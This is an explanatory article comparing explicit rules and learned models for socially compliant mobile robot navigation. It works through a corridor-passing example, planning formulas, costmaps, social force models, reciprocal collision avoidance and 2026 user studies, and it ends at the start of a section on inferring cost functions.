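# Socially compliant robot navigation: learned models of human movement or explicit rules

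## What socially compliant navigation is, and where rules and learning enter

Social robot navigation studies how mobile robots should move among people. These robots deliver parcels along pavements, carry supplies through hospitals and guide visitors round buildings, and people want them to do more than avoid collisions. A robot is *socially compliant* when its movement follows the norms of the place and leaves the people nearby safe, comfortable and unhindered. Engineers can specify this behaviour with explicit rules, which are requirements that a person can read and check, such as a minimum distance, a passing side or a speed limit. They can also use learned models, whose parameters are fitted to recorded human movement or simulated experience. Many systems combine rules and learned models, and researchers disagree about what each should handle.

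A robot 0.6 m wide is moving along a corridor 2.4 m wide toward two people walking side by side down the middle. Together they are 1.2 m across, which leaves 0.6 m on each side, just enough for the robot to pass with no gap. The robot could stop against the wall, but the pair would brush past it unless they moved. It could back up to the last doorway and wait. It could also keep to one side and carry on, relying on them to make room. If they stay side by side and shift to the far wall, the gap between them and the robot is 0.6 m. If they walk in single file along that wall, it is 1.2 m. Or the robot could say "excuse me" and let them choose what to do.

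The field began with two robot museum guides, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington in 1998, which handled thousands of tour requests among ordinary visitors. Their navigation software treated people as obstacles that do not react (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021, *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*), and much of the later research tries to correct this.

### What counts as compliant

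A quarter of a century after RHINO, the field still had no agreed definition of its subject. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, made that remark after a symposium on the topic, and then offered a definition of their own. A socially navigating robot, on their account, achieves its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it is "not degraded or is even enhanced". Eight principles spell this out:

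- safety: do no harm to people, other robots or the surroundings
- comfort: cause no annoyance or stress
- legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot is trying to do
- politeness: be considerate, for instance by not cutting people off
- social competency: follow the social, political and legal norms for sharing space
- understanding other agents: predict what they will do and accommodate it
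- proactivity: take the initiative when a deadlock threatens
- context: behave as the situation calls for

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven items as things to optimise alongside the robot's own task, and the last, context, as what determines the weight on each. In their example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may be less polite than one delivering the mail down the same passage.

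In the corridor, the principles conflict. Reversing to a doorway is considerate, but the pair may not understand why the robot is retreating. Moving early to one wall makes the robot's intention clear but commits it to a gap that may turn out not to exist. Speaking up resolves the deadlock, but two people then have to move for a machine.

In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) also found no explicit consensus, but gave a shorter list. At a minimum, they ask that a robot treat people as special, put their safety first, and keep disturbance, discomfort and confusion low. The list also includes showing where the robot intends to go and resolving conflicts in a social manner, even when this hinders its own task. The corridor case requires conflict resolution, but they observed that most research had left it alone because it depends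 on human intentions that are hard to predict.

Comfort is the principle that engineers most often turn into a number. The number usually comes from Edward T. Hall, the anthropologist who founded the study of how people use the space between them. Hall distinguished an intimate zone closer than 0.45 m, a personal zone from 0.45 m to 1.2 m, a social zone from 1.2 m to about 3.6 m, and a public zone beyond that. His figures describe how people deal with other people, and he did not mean them as strict limits. Preferred distances from strangers also differ between countries by tens of centimetres.

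Hall's two inner boundaries would make a robot behave very differently in the corridor. A robot that must stay 0.45 m away can pass the pair if they move over by at least 0.45 m, and they have 0.6 m of room to do so. A robot that must stay 1.2 m away can pass only if the pair go into single file and each person and the robot is touching a wall, so in practice it could not use the corridor while a pair was in it. Francis and colleagues allow for this, noting that the acceptable distance shrinks in a lift or a narrow passage.

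"Norm" also has two meanings. A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, and a prescriptive norm is what people think ought to be done. Psychologists mostly call the second kind injunctive, and McDonald and Crandall (2015) describe the distinction as durable in their field. People learn the two kinds differently. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) gives the example of a child who sees a sister share a toy, which is evidence of what people do, and then hears their mother praise the sharing, which is evidence of what people approve of.

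Video of a corridor might show that people walking in pairs mostly stay side by side and leave others to squeeze past. If asked, the same people might say that a pair should move into single file. A model trained on the video would reproduce the habit, while someone writing rules would be more likely to write down the opinion. But rules can also come from habits, as when a law adopts one, and training data can contain opinions, as when someone records it by steering a robot with deliberate courtesy.

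### How researchers measure it

By the time Francis and colleagues wrote, surveys had found close to a hundred metrics in use. Software can compute many of them from recorded positions. The simplest is the smallest distance between robot and person during a run. Another is the share of the run in which the nearest person is within a set distance, often 0.5 m. Time to collision is how long the robot and person would take to touch if both kept going in a straight line. A very low value without contact marks a near collision. Some researchers instead score a robot by how closely its path matches a human demonstration.

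Checking whether a robot hinders people requires other measures. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of participants build block towers at workstations around a small room while a robot drove back and forth among them. They counted workstation visits per second for both the people and the robot, and recorded how far each strayed from a direct, smooth path. After every trial, the participants rated their discomfort on a nine-point scale and their workload on a 21-point scale.

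Many researchers regard ratings by the people involved as the gold standard. Such ratings can reveal problems that an onlooker would hardly notice. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) staged five everyday encounters, including a head-on approach and a blind corner. Right after each run, they asked the participant to agree or disagree with statements such as "The robot nearly collided with me". In one run at the blind corner, for example, the robot drove onto the participant's foot. The participant strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them and strongly agreed that it had nearly collided with them head-on.

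People's ratings of a robot don't always match the distance it keeps from them. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, collected both measures in 320 runs of a real robot, with eight versions of its planner (the software that chooses path and speed), eight scenarios and 30 volunteers. When the robot met one person head-on in a hallway, two of the planners kept almost the same average distance, 2.24 m and 2.22 m, but participants rated the first 3.60 out of 5 and the second 2.60. The second planner turned about four times as much and failed in two of its five runs, so the low score has more than one possible cause.

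The contrast was starker in a narrow turn, where a person came out of the passage that the robot had to enter. The planner that stayed farthest from people, at 0.83 m, scored 2.38 and reached its goal in only one of five runs, because it kept stopping halfway round the corner just as the person appeared. A planner that did not treat people specially kept 0.50 m away and scored 3.85, the best of the eight. There were only five runs per combination, and Trepella and colleagues treat most such differences as tendencies, but a robot that maximised distance would still have done badly with these participants.

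Ratings also depend on who gives them. Francis and colleagues report that robots that had performed well around their developers later collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

### The parts of a navigation system

A robot's navigation software is usually a chain of components, each passing its result to the next.

*Sensing and tracking* comes first. Laser scanners and cameras measure the surroundings, and software picks out the people and estimates each person's position and speed. Laboratory studies often bypass this step. Stratton and colleagues and Trepella and colleagues tracked their participants with motion-capture cameras around the room, so their results describe a robot that almost never loses track of anyone. A robot in a real corridor might mistake two people side by side for one wide object.

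*Route planning* finds a path from the robot's current position to its destination on a map of fixed things such as walls and doors. It produces a series of waypoints and generally does not account for passers-by. For the robot in the corridor, the route is straight ahead.

*Prediction* estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method, constant-velocity prediction, assumes everyone keeps walking at their current speed and in the same direction. Without prediction, a robot tends to get in people's way. It can also set off what Mavrogiannis and colleagues call the "reciprocal dance", in which the robot surprises a person, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two dodge back and forth.

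*Local planning* uses the route and the predictions to choose the robot's motion many times a second. Trepella and colleagues, for example, ran all their planners at 20 decisions a second. Singamaneni and colleagues sort the methods into those that generate or simulate possible trajectories, those that treat goals as attracting forces and obstacles as repelling ones, and those that use a learned model to turn sensor readings into a velocity command.

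A separate *emergency stop* halts the robot when something comes too close, whatever the planner has chosen. Francis and colleagues advise anyone testing a new policy around people to have either an automatic safety layer like this or a person ready to stop the robot.

### The planning problem written out

Model predictive control, or MPC, is a common form of local planning. The robot plans a few seconds ahead using a prediction of people's motion, carries out only the first step, then plans again from wherever everyone has got to. Stratton and colleagues use a standard version. Write r(k) for the robot's position at step k, h(k) for the positions of the people, and u(k) for the robot's speed and steering. The planner chooses the controls that minimise

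Σ [ a · Goal(r(k)) + b · People(r(k), h(k)) + c · Walls(r(k)) ], summed over steps k = 1 to T,

subject to

r(k+1) = g(r(k), u(k))

h(k+1) = f(recent positions of the robot and the people).

*Goal* is the square of the distance between the robot and its destination, so plans that make progress are penalised less. *People* is the sum of the penalties for intruding on each person's space. One common choice, also used in *Winding Through* (2021), is an asymmetric bell-shaped function centred on the person, so the penalty is high close by and fades with distance at different rates in different directions. *Walls* is 1 if any part of the robot would cross the edge of the free space and 0 otherwise. The weights a, b and c set how the planner trades off these terms. The function f is the prediction, and g describes how the robot responds to its controls, which stops the planner from choosing movements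 that wheels cannot perform, such as a sideways jump.

In *Bi3*, the dataset from the same study, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) report a planner that looked 4.8 seconds ahead, in 12 steps of 0.4 seconds, and compared 2,000 sampled trajectories each time. They capped the robot's speed at 0.3 m/s. If a person approaches head-on at 1 m/s, such a planner starts to take account of the meeting when the person is about 6 m away.

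If f is constant-velocity prediction, it forecasts that the pair will keep walking down the middle of the corridor. The gap then falls to zero whether the robot drives along the wall or stands still against it. Reversing at 0.3 m/s from people walking at 1 m/s only postpones the meeting, unless a doorway is close. Every plan therefore carries a large penalty. If f instead forecasts that the pair will move over by 0.6 m as the robot approaches, keeping to the wall and driving on carries only a small one. The robot's behaviour is nearly opposite in the two cases, although only f has changed.

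### Four places for a rule or a learned model

The formula shows four places where a designer can choose between rules and learning: the prediction, the cost function, the policy and the hard limits.

Stratton and colleagues showed that the prediction method can be changed separately from the rest of the controller by fitting five predictors into the same model predictive controller (MPC). The first ignored people, the second assumed they would stand still, and the third assumed they would keep a constant velocity, which is in effect a one-line rule about how people walk. The fourth, the Human Scene Transformer, is a neural network that learned to forecast movement from recordings of pedestrians. The fifth, CoHAN, computes paths for the robot and the people together, assuming that both will give way, which researchers call cooperative collision avoidance. The last two took more computing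 time, so the control loop ran 20 times a second with the network and 8 with CoHAN, compared with 50 for the simple predictors.

Engineers set the robot's priorities in the cost, which makes it a kind of rule even if nobody calls it one. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a corridor planner gives the term for people a weight of 1,000,000, the goal terms 1,000 each, and keeping to the reference path 5,000. Anyone can inspect and dispute these weights, but their effect on behaviour is harder to judge because the terms have different units and only the product of each weight and its term matters. The cost can also be learned. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the costs that the demonstrator seems to be minimising. A newer approach uses vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text.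 In one system that Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) describe in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, such a model recommends a socially suitable motion based on the scene, and the planner adds a penalty for departing from it.

A policy is a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. MPC with hand-written parts is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images directly into wheel speeds. The network replaces the chain of components, which removes the hand-tuning and the errors that pass from one component to the next, but it leaves no separate cost or prediction to inspect. The survey *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020) found that most learning research took this end-to-end approach, although its reliability outside the laboratory was unproven. Other systems combine learning with MPC.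 In *HiCrowd* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a specified reward) picks only a point for the robot to follow, and an MPC with constant-velocity prediction drives the robot.

The formula above assigns a cost to contact with a person but does not forbid it, so a large enough reduction in other costs could in principle outweigh the cost of contact. A hard limit rules the option out entirely. The speed cap of 0.3 m/s is a hard limit, and so is the range of 0 to 0.6 m/s that Trepella and colleagues allowed their robot, which meant that it could never have backed out of the corridor. For distance, Cai and colleagues write the limit as a minimum clearance from every nearby person at every step of the plan. When no plan satisfies this limit, the robot can only stop. If it stops when a reasonable way through exists, the result is called the freezing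 robot problem.

A hand-written rule that sets a minimum clearance between robot and pedestrians applies to their future positions, so the robot has to forecast them. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), the planner must keep a circle around the robot from overlapping a circle around each pedestrian, and a learned model predicts where the pedestrians' circles will be. An error in that prediction can let the robot come closer than the rule allows.

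Almost everyone in this field proposes combining rules with learning. They disagree about which parts to learn, and about which should take priority when rules and learned behavior conflict. Suppose a robot meets two people in a corridor. Its learned policy keeps driving because pairs in its training data made room, but a rule requires it to stop if a constant-velocity forecast puts it within 0.45 m of either person. The robot stops if the rule can override the policy; otherwise it keeps going and leaves the two people to step aside.

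## The case for explicit rules

People who favour explicit rules often argue that rules make a robot's misbehaviour easier to investigate and correct. Suppose a hospital robot passes a patient at 0.3 m and frightens them. If its planner sets a minimum distance, an engineer can check that limit and replay the sensor recordings to find out whether the limit was too small or the tracking failed. If the limit was too small, the engineer can change one line and rerun the old test cases. A ward manager who has never written software can also read the limit and object to it. The limit applies from the robot's first day in a new building, before anyone has recorded how people walk there.

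If the policy is a neural network, no single parameter sets the distance the robot keeps from people. To change that distance, an engineer has to collect more examples, retrain the network, and then check whether the robot's behaviour has changed in other situations.

In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) described a gap between research and practice. To the best of their knowledge, most service robots in use still ran geometric planners, which work from positions, shapes and velocities with hand-written costs or constraints. Companies could test these planners rigorously, deploy them with confidence and debug them easily, so they rarely put learned planners into their fleets. This was an informed impression, not a count, and the researchers themselves wanted to combine the two approaches. They also had some evidence on unfamiliar settings. A policy trained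 on campus recordings did much worse in encounters staged in a laboratory, while a geometric planner did about as well as before.

### What robot makers have said since

Many developers build on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free toolkit, and on Nav2, the successor to its original navigation software. Nav2's developers say more than 300 companies trust it. Engineers assemble a robot's behaviour from interchangeable planners and "behaviour trees", diagrams that set out the order of actions and what to do when one fails. In March 2024, according to the *Navigation Working Group Meeting Minutes*, the developers made a method called MPPI the default controller in Nav2's standard start-up. MPPI is a form of MPC that samples many possible motions and scores them with a cost function. In Nav2, engineers put this function together by hand. A large part of the industry evidently still starts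 from hand-written cost functions, though the company count doesn't measure how many robots run the software unmodified.

Makers of pavement delivery robots now describe more of a mixture of learning and explicit rules. In 2023 Starship Technologies was still working with Loomets on a custom tree search, which branches out through possible movements and looks for a smooth, safe one (Loomets, 2023, *Motion and Path Planning for a Differential Drive Robot*). Serve Robotics describes its software as end-to-end learning combined with rule-based safety constraints. In August 2025 it bought Vayu, which builds large AI models for delivery robots, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, reported that Serve expected to train more capable navigation models as a result.

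Nefedov (2026), who runs Avride's delivery business, wrote in *Context is king* that its robots do not use vision-language models to drive, because a model in the cloud would add delay and fail when the connection did. Smaller neural networks on board detect cyclists, children and wheelchairs. These are companies' own descriptions, and none gives enough detail to tell how much of the steering is learned. The 2023 observation probably still holds for robots built on standard Nav2, but it needs qualifying for pavement robots, since at least one large operator says it uses rules to constrain a learned system.

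### Choosing a speed and a turn

RHINO, the museum guide robot from Bonn, used the dynamic window approach, one of the oldest methods still in wide use. This approach searches directly among the speeds and turning rates that the motors can deliver. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, reported driving RHINO safely at up to 0.95 m/s in places where people were present.

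Take a robot moving at 0.5 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 0.5 m/s². Within the next quarter of a second it can reach any speed between 0.375 and 0.625 m/s, and a similar range of turning rates. These combinations are the "window", and each one traces an arc across the floor. The planner throws out every arc on which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle. If an obstacle lies 0.3 m along an arc, the highest permissible speed is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.55 m/s. It then scores the remaining combinations:

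score = a · Progress + b · Speed + c · Clearance

The robot scores each possible arc on progress toward the goal, forward speed, and clearance, which is the distance to the next obstacle on the arc. It follows the highest-scoring arc briefly, then scores the options again. Anyone can check by hand why it chose one arc over another.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that the obstacle stands still. Suppose the same robot is moving at 1 m/s and a person 2 m ahead is walking toward it at 1 m/s. The stopping test permits any speed up to 1.41 m/s, so the planner lets the robot continue. But the robot needs two seconds to stop, and even if it brakes immediately, it meets the person after about 1.2 seconds, while still moving. Missura and Bennewitz made this criticism in *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach* and replaced the collision test with one that accounts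 for the motion of other objects. The rest of the method could stay the same, which is a fair example of what defenders of rules mean by being able to change one part.

One can also construct layouts in which the robot, even with no people around, stays safe but never reaches its goal, as Ögren and Leonard (2002) pointed out in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*.

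### Costs around people

The scores above don't account for manners. Engineers usually add them through a costmap, a grid over the floor in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is for the robot to be there. In 2014 David Lu proposed splitting the costmap into layers, so that engineers could add or remove one kind of consideration without changing the others. The bottom layer holds walls and other fixed things from the map. Above it, one layer holds obstacles the sensors have just detected, and another adds a buffer around everything solid.

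Social layers go on top. One adds cost around each person, in a shape that depends on what the person is doing. For someone walking, the cost extends forward over the ground they are about to use. For someone standing still, it extends backward, since people dislike a robot coming up behind them. Another layer adds cost on the person's right so that the robot passes on their left, as two people who both keep right would.

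The planner then looks for the route with the lowest total penalty. Suppose each 10 cm cell has a penalty of 1, and the direct route crosses six cells near a person, with an average extra penalty of 3 each. These extras total 18, so the robot takes a detour with no extra penalties if it adds less than 1.8 m. Doubling the extra penalty around people raises that limit to 3.6 m. In a narrow corridor with no detour, the robot still drives through the high-penalty cells.

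### Social forces

A costmap describes places to avoid. The social force model describes how a pedestrian moves, and engineers can use it either to forecast people or to drive the robot. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that walkers accelerate as if forces were acting on them, although the "forces" stand for motivation and nothing physically pushes. For each pedestrian:

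dw/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ Push(people) + Σ Push(walls) + Σ Pull(attractions) + random variation

Here w is the velocity the pedestrian currently prefers and v is the actual velocity, which matches w up to a maximum speed. The desired speed is v₀, e is the direction of the destination, and τ is the time the pedestrian takes to return to the desired velocity after a disturbance. The sums run over everyone and everything nearby. Attractions include friends, street performers and shop windows.

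In their simulations, Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a τ of 0.5 seconds, so someone starting from rest accelerates at about 2.7 m/s². The push from a person standing still at distance d is 7e^(−d/0.3), in m/s². That gives 0.25 at 1 m and 1.3 at half a metre, so a bystander has little effect until the walker gets close. A moving person has a larger reach, with the strongest repulsion covering the strip they will walk over in the next two seconds. The model halves the effect of anything outside the walker's 200° field of view.

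Simulations using these terms, without the attractions and the randomness, produced two crowd patterns that no rule specified. On a walkway 10 m wide, people heading the same way formed about four lanes. At a narrow door, one group passed through until pressure from the other side stopped it, and then the direction reversed. Observers had seen both patterns in real crowds.

The social force model doesn't fit neatly into either the rule-based or the learned category. Helbing and Molnár wrote each term by hand, but chose the numbers to be compatible with measurements of real pedestrians. Other researchers fit the numbers automatically, which makes the result a learned model by the definition used here, though with a handful of parameters instead of millions. Each number still has a meaning after fitting. An engineer who reads σ = 0.3 m knows how quickly the push fades with distance, and can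 override the fitted value if the robot goes too close to people.

### Sharing the avoidance

When two people meet head-on, both usually shift a little. Velocity obstacles, which Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller described in 1998, account for only one party's adjustment. The planner finds every velocity that would cause a collision if the other party kept to its present course, then picks one outside that set. If both parties do this, both swerve, find their old courses clear again, and swing back. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), by Jur van den Berg and colleagues, addresses this oscillation by assigning each party half of the necessary change in velocity.

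A robot and a pedestrian approach each other head-on at 1 m/s each, with their centres 4 m apart. Treat both as discs whose radii add up to 0.6 m, so they touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. Relative to the pedestrian, the robot is moving at 2 m/s straight at the pedestrian's centre. To avoid contact, this relative velocity has to point along a line that just grazes a circle of radius 0.6 m around that centre. The grazing line makes an angle with the straight line whose sine is 0.6/4, which is about 8.6°. The shortest change that brings the relative velocity onto the grazing line is perpendicular to it:

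2 × 0.6/4 = 0.30 m/s

Each party changes its velocity by 0.15 m/s, almost entirely sideways. The robot turns by about 9° and hardly slows down. Two seconds later they pass with no gap, so in practice engineers enlarge the radius to leave room.

If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and does nothing, the robot's share of the velocity change leaves only 0.30 m between their centres at the closest point, half of what they need. If the robot holds that course, they collide after about 1.75 seconds. ORCA can prevent this because it recalculates. Each time, the robot makes half of the remaining change, so its total goes from 0.15 to about 0.22 and then 0.26 m/s. At 20 decisions a second, it makes nearly the whole 0.30 m/s change within a quarter of a second, if the wheels can respond that fast, and turns by about 17°. At one decision a second, it would still hit the pedestrian. A robot that first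 detects the person at 2 m needs a larger change of 0.60 m/s.

ORCA's safety proof assumes that everyone follows the method, which pedestrians haven't agreed to do. If a pedestrian steps toward the same wall as the robot, their sideways movements cancel out and they remain on a collision course. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, mention a later planner, AVOCADO, that drops the fixed half share of the avoidance and instead estimates how much each neighbour is cooperating from its behaviour.

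### Conventions that people already follow

Two people who both keep right will not step toward the same wall. In the head-on example, left and right are equally good for the robot, so a small sensor error could determine which side it picks. With a keep-right rule, the robot chooses its side before it gets close to the person. The rule takes one line of code or one costmap layer to implement, and a visitor can learn it from a sign. It has to match local habit, but the engineer can look up which side people use instead of collecting hours of recordings. Some conventions, such as giving way to pedestrians, are also part of pavement law.

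Other conventions are easy to state but hard to apply. Nearly everyone would agree that a robot should not drive between two people who are talking. To enforce this, an engineer has to define talking in terms of laser scanner data. The rule might look for two people less than 1.5 m apart, facing each other and moving at under 0.2 m/s, and put a high penalty on the map cells between them. This definition could include strangers waiting on opposite sides of a lift door, and it would miss friends chatting side by side on a bench. Adding cameras and a learned detector would help, but whether the written rule applies would then depend on a learned model.

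### Two corridor experiments from 2026

In July 2026, researchers at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan published two experiments in which social forces drove a robot. The larger one is the study that discusses AVOCADO. The robot's wheels could slide it sideways, but Jafari and colleagues disabled this in software so that it moved like most wheeled robots. Their software computed how the robot would move if someone were dragging it by a point half a metre from its centre of rotation, then sent the resulting speed and turn to the wheels.

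One study compared two rules for the push from a pedestrian. The push grows as the distance shrinks under the first rule, and as the *projected time-to-collision* shrinks under the second. That time is the distance divided by the closing speed, so a robot and pedestrian 2 m apart and closing at 2 m/s have one second. With the study's parameters, the distance rule then gives a push of about 44 newtons and the time rule about 148. If they are closing at only 1 m/s, the distance rule still gives 44 newtons, but the time rule gives about 5. A larger push also lowers the robot's target speed.

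Jafari and colleagues ran hundreds of simulated encounters to find the values of three parameters in each rule that gave the highest sum of a comfort score and a speed score. The comfort score depended on the smallest time-to-collision in the encounter. They had to exclude extreme settings, because a robot could get a high total by driving straight ahead at full speed and leaving the pedestrian to dodge.

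Then 32 volunteers walked toward the real robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide, five times with each rule. For comparison, trained operators steered the robot by remote control, at a fixed 1.4 m/s for half the volunteers and 2.8 m/s for the other half. Throughout, the volunteers believed the robot was autonomous. After each run they rated its comfort, smoothness, distance and speed from 1 to 5.

| What controlled the robot | Smallest time-to-collision (mean) | Smallest distance (mean) | Comfort rating (median) |
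|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | 0.58 s | 0.73 m | 3 |
| Time rule | 1.01 s | 0.99 m | 4 |
| Operator at 1.4 m/s | 0.71 s | 0.95 m | 4 |
| Operator at 2.8 m/s | 0.53 s | 1.02 m | 4 |

The robot passed the volunteers without a collision in all 320 autonomous runs. Jafari and colleagues compare this with results for ORCA from other laboratories. ORCA succeeded in 73% of trials in one study and came within 0.48 m of people on average in another. The researchers acknowledge that the tests differed too much to rank the methods.

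Changing one term of a written rule from distance to time raised the comfort rating by a full point, with the same robot and the same people. The time rule also made the robot considerably slower near pedestrians, so part of the gain may come from the lower speed. Jafari and colleagues think retuning the distance rule might close much of the gap in comfort ratings.

The operators' results are less encouraging for rules. Volunteers who met both found the operator at 1.4 m/s somewhat more comfortable than the time rule, although the operator left a shorter time-to-collision and about the same distance. The difference in comfort was statistically borderline. They also rated the operator's steering as smoother, with a median of 5 against 4. Jafari and colleagues suspect that smoothness explains the difference in comfort, but say nobody knows which features of a movement make it feel smooth to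 a walker. An engineer can't write a rule for a quality no one has defined, but a model trained on the operators' steering might learn it.

The same paper includes a proof that the robot's speeds stay bounded. The proof treats each wall and pedestrian as a source of energy and shows that if the total energy is limited, so are the robot's forward and turning speeds. The limit on energy from walls follows from the formula, but the limit for pedestrians is assumed. The bound is also loose, since a single wall may contribute up to 150 joules, enough to move the 25 kg robot at about 3.5 m/s. The proof shows that the robot won't speed up without limit, but not that it will avoid hitting someone.

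*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that added prediction to both rules. The software predicted movement over the next two seconds by assuming constant velocity, calculated the push at each moment, and used the average. Ten men from a mechanical engineering department met the robot 20 times each, five times per version, for a total of 200 runs. Prediction made no statistically significant difference to any of the four ratings. For comfort, the p-values were 0.67 with the distance rule and 0.29 with the time rule, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. However, an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a modest effect, and nobody had tuned the predictive versions separately.

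With the time rule, the robot tended to slow down early and almost stop just before it reached the pedestrian. Some participants took this for hesitation and reported more discomfort. Yet the robot was slower near the pedestrian and left a longer time-to-collision than with the distance rule. It also turned more sharply.

The volunteers in both groups were young, already had a high opinion of robots, and met the robot one at a time, head-on. In the larger study, the robot also travelled through a group of pedestrians on a real pavement, but only as a demonstration.

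### Conflicts, context and tuning

Critics of explicit rules say that sensible rules contradict one another. For example, two people may be talking by the right-hand wall of a corridor while a third walks toward the robot on the left. The robot would disrupt the conversation if it kept right and enter the walker's path if it went around them. A planner that uses a costmap adds up the penalties and selects the route with the lowest total, but someone may have chosen the weights for quite different situations. In a social force model, the repulsion from people can cancel the attraction of the goal, so the robot stops moving.

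Supporters of explicit rules can reply that the conflict exists however the robot is built, and that written rules at least make it visible. An engineer can put the rules in order: never touch anyone, then never split a group, then keep right. In this corridor the robot would slow down, let the walker pass and go round on the left. If the hospital dislikes that order, it can have it changed. A learned model also settles the conflict, but nobody can look up how. This is a good reply as long as the list is short. The seven principles that Francis and colleagues want to trade off against one another already make 21 pairs, and a fixed order has to be right for all of them.

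A fixed order of priority among the rules also has to suit every situation, but the right order can change, as when a hospital robot is rushing a drug to a doctor. Engineers can write rules for many of these differences. Nav2 lets a robot use different behaviour trees for different jobs, and operators can mark zones on the map where it must slow down or stay out. This works for wards, lifts and school entrances, because their locations are known in advance.

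It doesn't work for events. Nefedov gives the example of a police officer on the pavement, who might be walking home after a shift or guarding a crime scene. Fresh cement can look just like ordinary pavement. Avride handles such cases with a written list of situations to watch for, which it gives to a vision-language model as instructions. The robot sends the model a picture every few seconds, and if the model finds a match on the list, a human assistant looks at the live video. The list is a fully explicit rule, since anyone can read and edit it, but a learned model determines whether the rule applies, and a person decides what to do.

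Engineers complain from experience about having to tune explicit rules. Dobrevski and Skočaj, in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, note that the dynamic window approach depends heavily on the weights in its cost function, which stay fixed while the surroundings change. The Taiwanese experiments show the same problem on a small scale. The two studies used the same make of robot in a hallway of the same width, but between them the researchers still had to use trial and error to raise the strength of the distance rule from 125 to 183.5 newtons and cut a constant in the time rule from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. Raj and colleagues argue that in some social situations no amount of tuning will make a geometric planner both safe and efficient. Motional, which makes driverless cars, similarly says that rule-based driving systems struggle to emulate the intuition and experience that human drivers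 rely on.

Defenders of rules can answer that untuned rule-based planners are better than this suggests, since Raj and colleagues also found that geometric planners on default settings matched human demonstrations in most of the situations they replayed. Learned planners need adjusting too, and according to Dobrevski and Skočaj, such planners cannot guarantee a collision-free path when the input is unlike anything in training. A social force model has perhaps ten numbers to adjust, and an engineer can restore the old values if a change makes the robot navigate worse.

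I think the harder problem is knowing what to tune against.

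## The case for learning from how people move

Supporters of learned models want robots to learn how to move from people. Pedestrians pass one another all day with little trouble, and anyone with suitable sensors can record how they do it. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023) lists some of their habits: they form lanes in crowds, signal their intentions by gaze and posture, queue to enter congested areas and give way to someone in a rush. Hardly anyone has written these norms down, so it is hard to design a cost function for them by hand.

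Baghi and Dudek (2021) write in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that attempts to code such norms often produce fragile behaviour that depends on thresholds. A robot with a 1.5 m limit for recognising a conversation would go round a pair standing 1.4 m apart, but drive between them if one took half a step back.

The right behaviour also depends on the place and the crowd. An engineer could write a different distance for each setting, but Kuderer (2015) points out in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation* that keeping farther from obstacles takes the robot longer, so changing one weight upsets its balance with the rest. Recordings of human movement show how people make these trade-offs.

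Developers mainly use recordings to train a network that forecasts where people will go, infer a cost function for the planner, or train a policy that copies the demonstrator's actions.

### Forecasting people's paths

A trajectory predictor uses everyone's positions over the last few seconds to predict where each person may be over the next few. Social GAN (Gupta et al., 2018), a well-known example, typically takes eight positions per person, 0.4 seconds apart, and predicts the next twelve, so it uses 3.2 seconds of walking to forecast the next 4.8.

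One part of the network condenses each person's positions, in order, into a list of numbers. A second part combines each person's list with those of the people around them, so the forecast for one walker can depend on the others. A third part turns the result and some random numbers into a future path, one step at a time. Different random numbers give different paths. The pair in the corridor might shift to the left wall in one forecast and go into single file in another.

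The randomness matters because people in the same situation take different paths. If half pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the single path with the smallest average squared error can go straight through the pillar. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by generating several paths during training and penalising only the one nearest to the person's actual path. They also trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell real paths from generated ones, and trained the path generator to produce paths it would classify as real. *NaviGAN* (2020) uses the same adversarial training to plan a robot's path, with a discriminator trained to recognise socially compliant paths.

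The Human Scene Transformer, which Stratton and colleagues ran on their robot in 2026, replaces the combining step with *attention*. For each person at each moment, the network calculates how much weight to give every other person and moment. It can also take in body pose and the shape of the surroundings. It predicts several possible futures for the whole group, with a probability for each.

Researchers usually score predictors by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. If a forecast is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m at four successive steps, its ADE is 0.25 m. For models that produce many forecasts, papers often report only the error of the best of 20. This can make a model look more useful than it is, because a robot can't know in advance which forecast will be the most accurate. A lower ADE also doesn't necessarily improve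 the robot's navigation.

### Inferring a cost function

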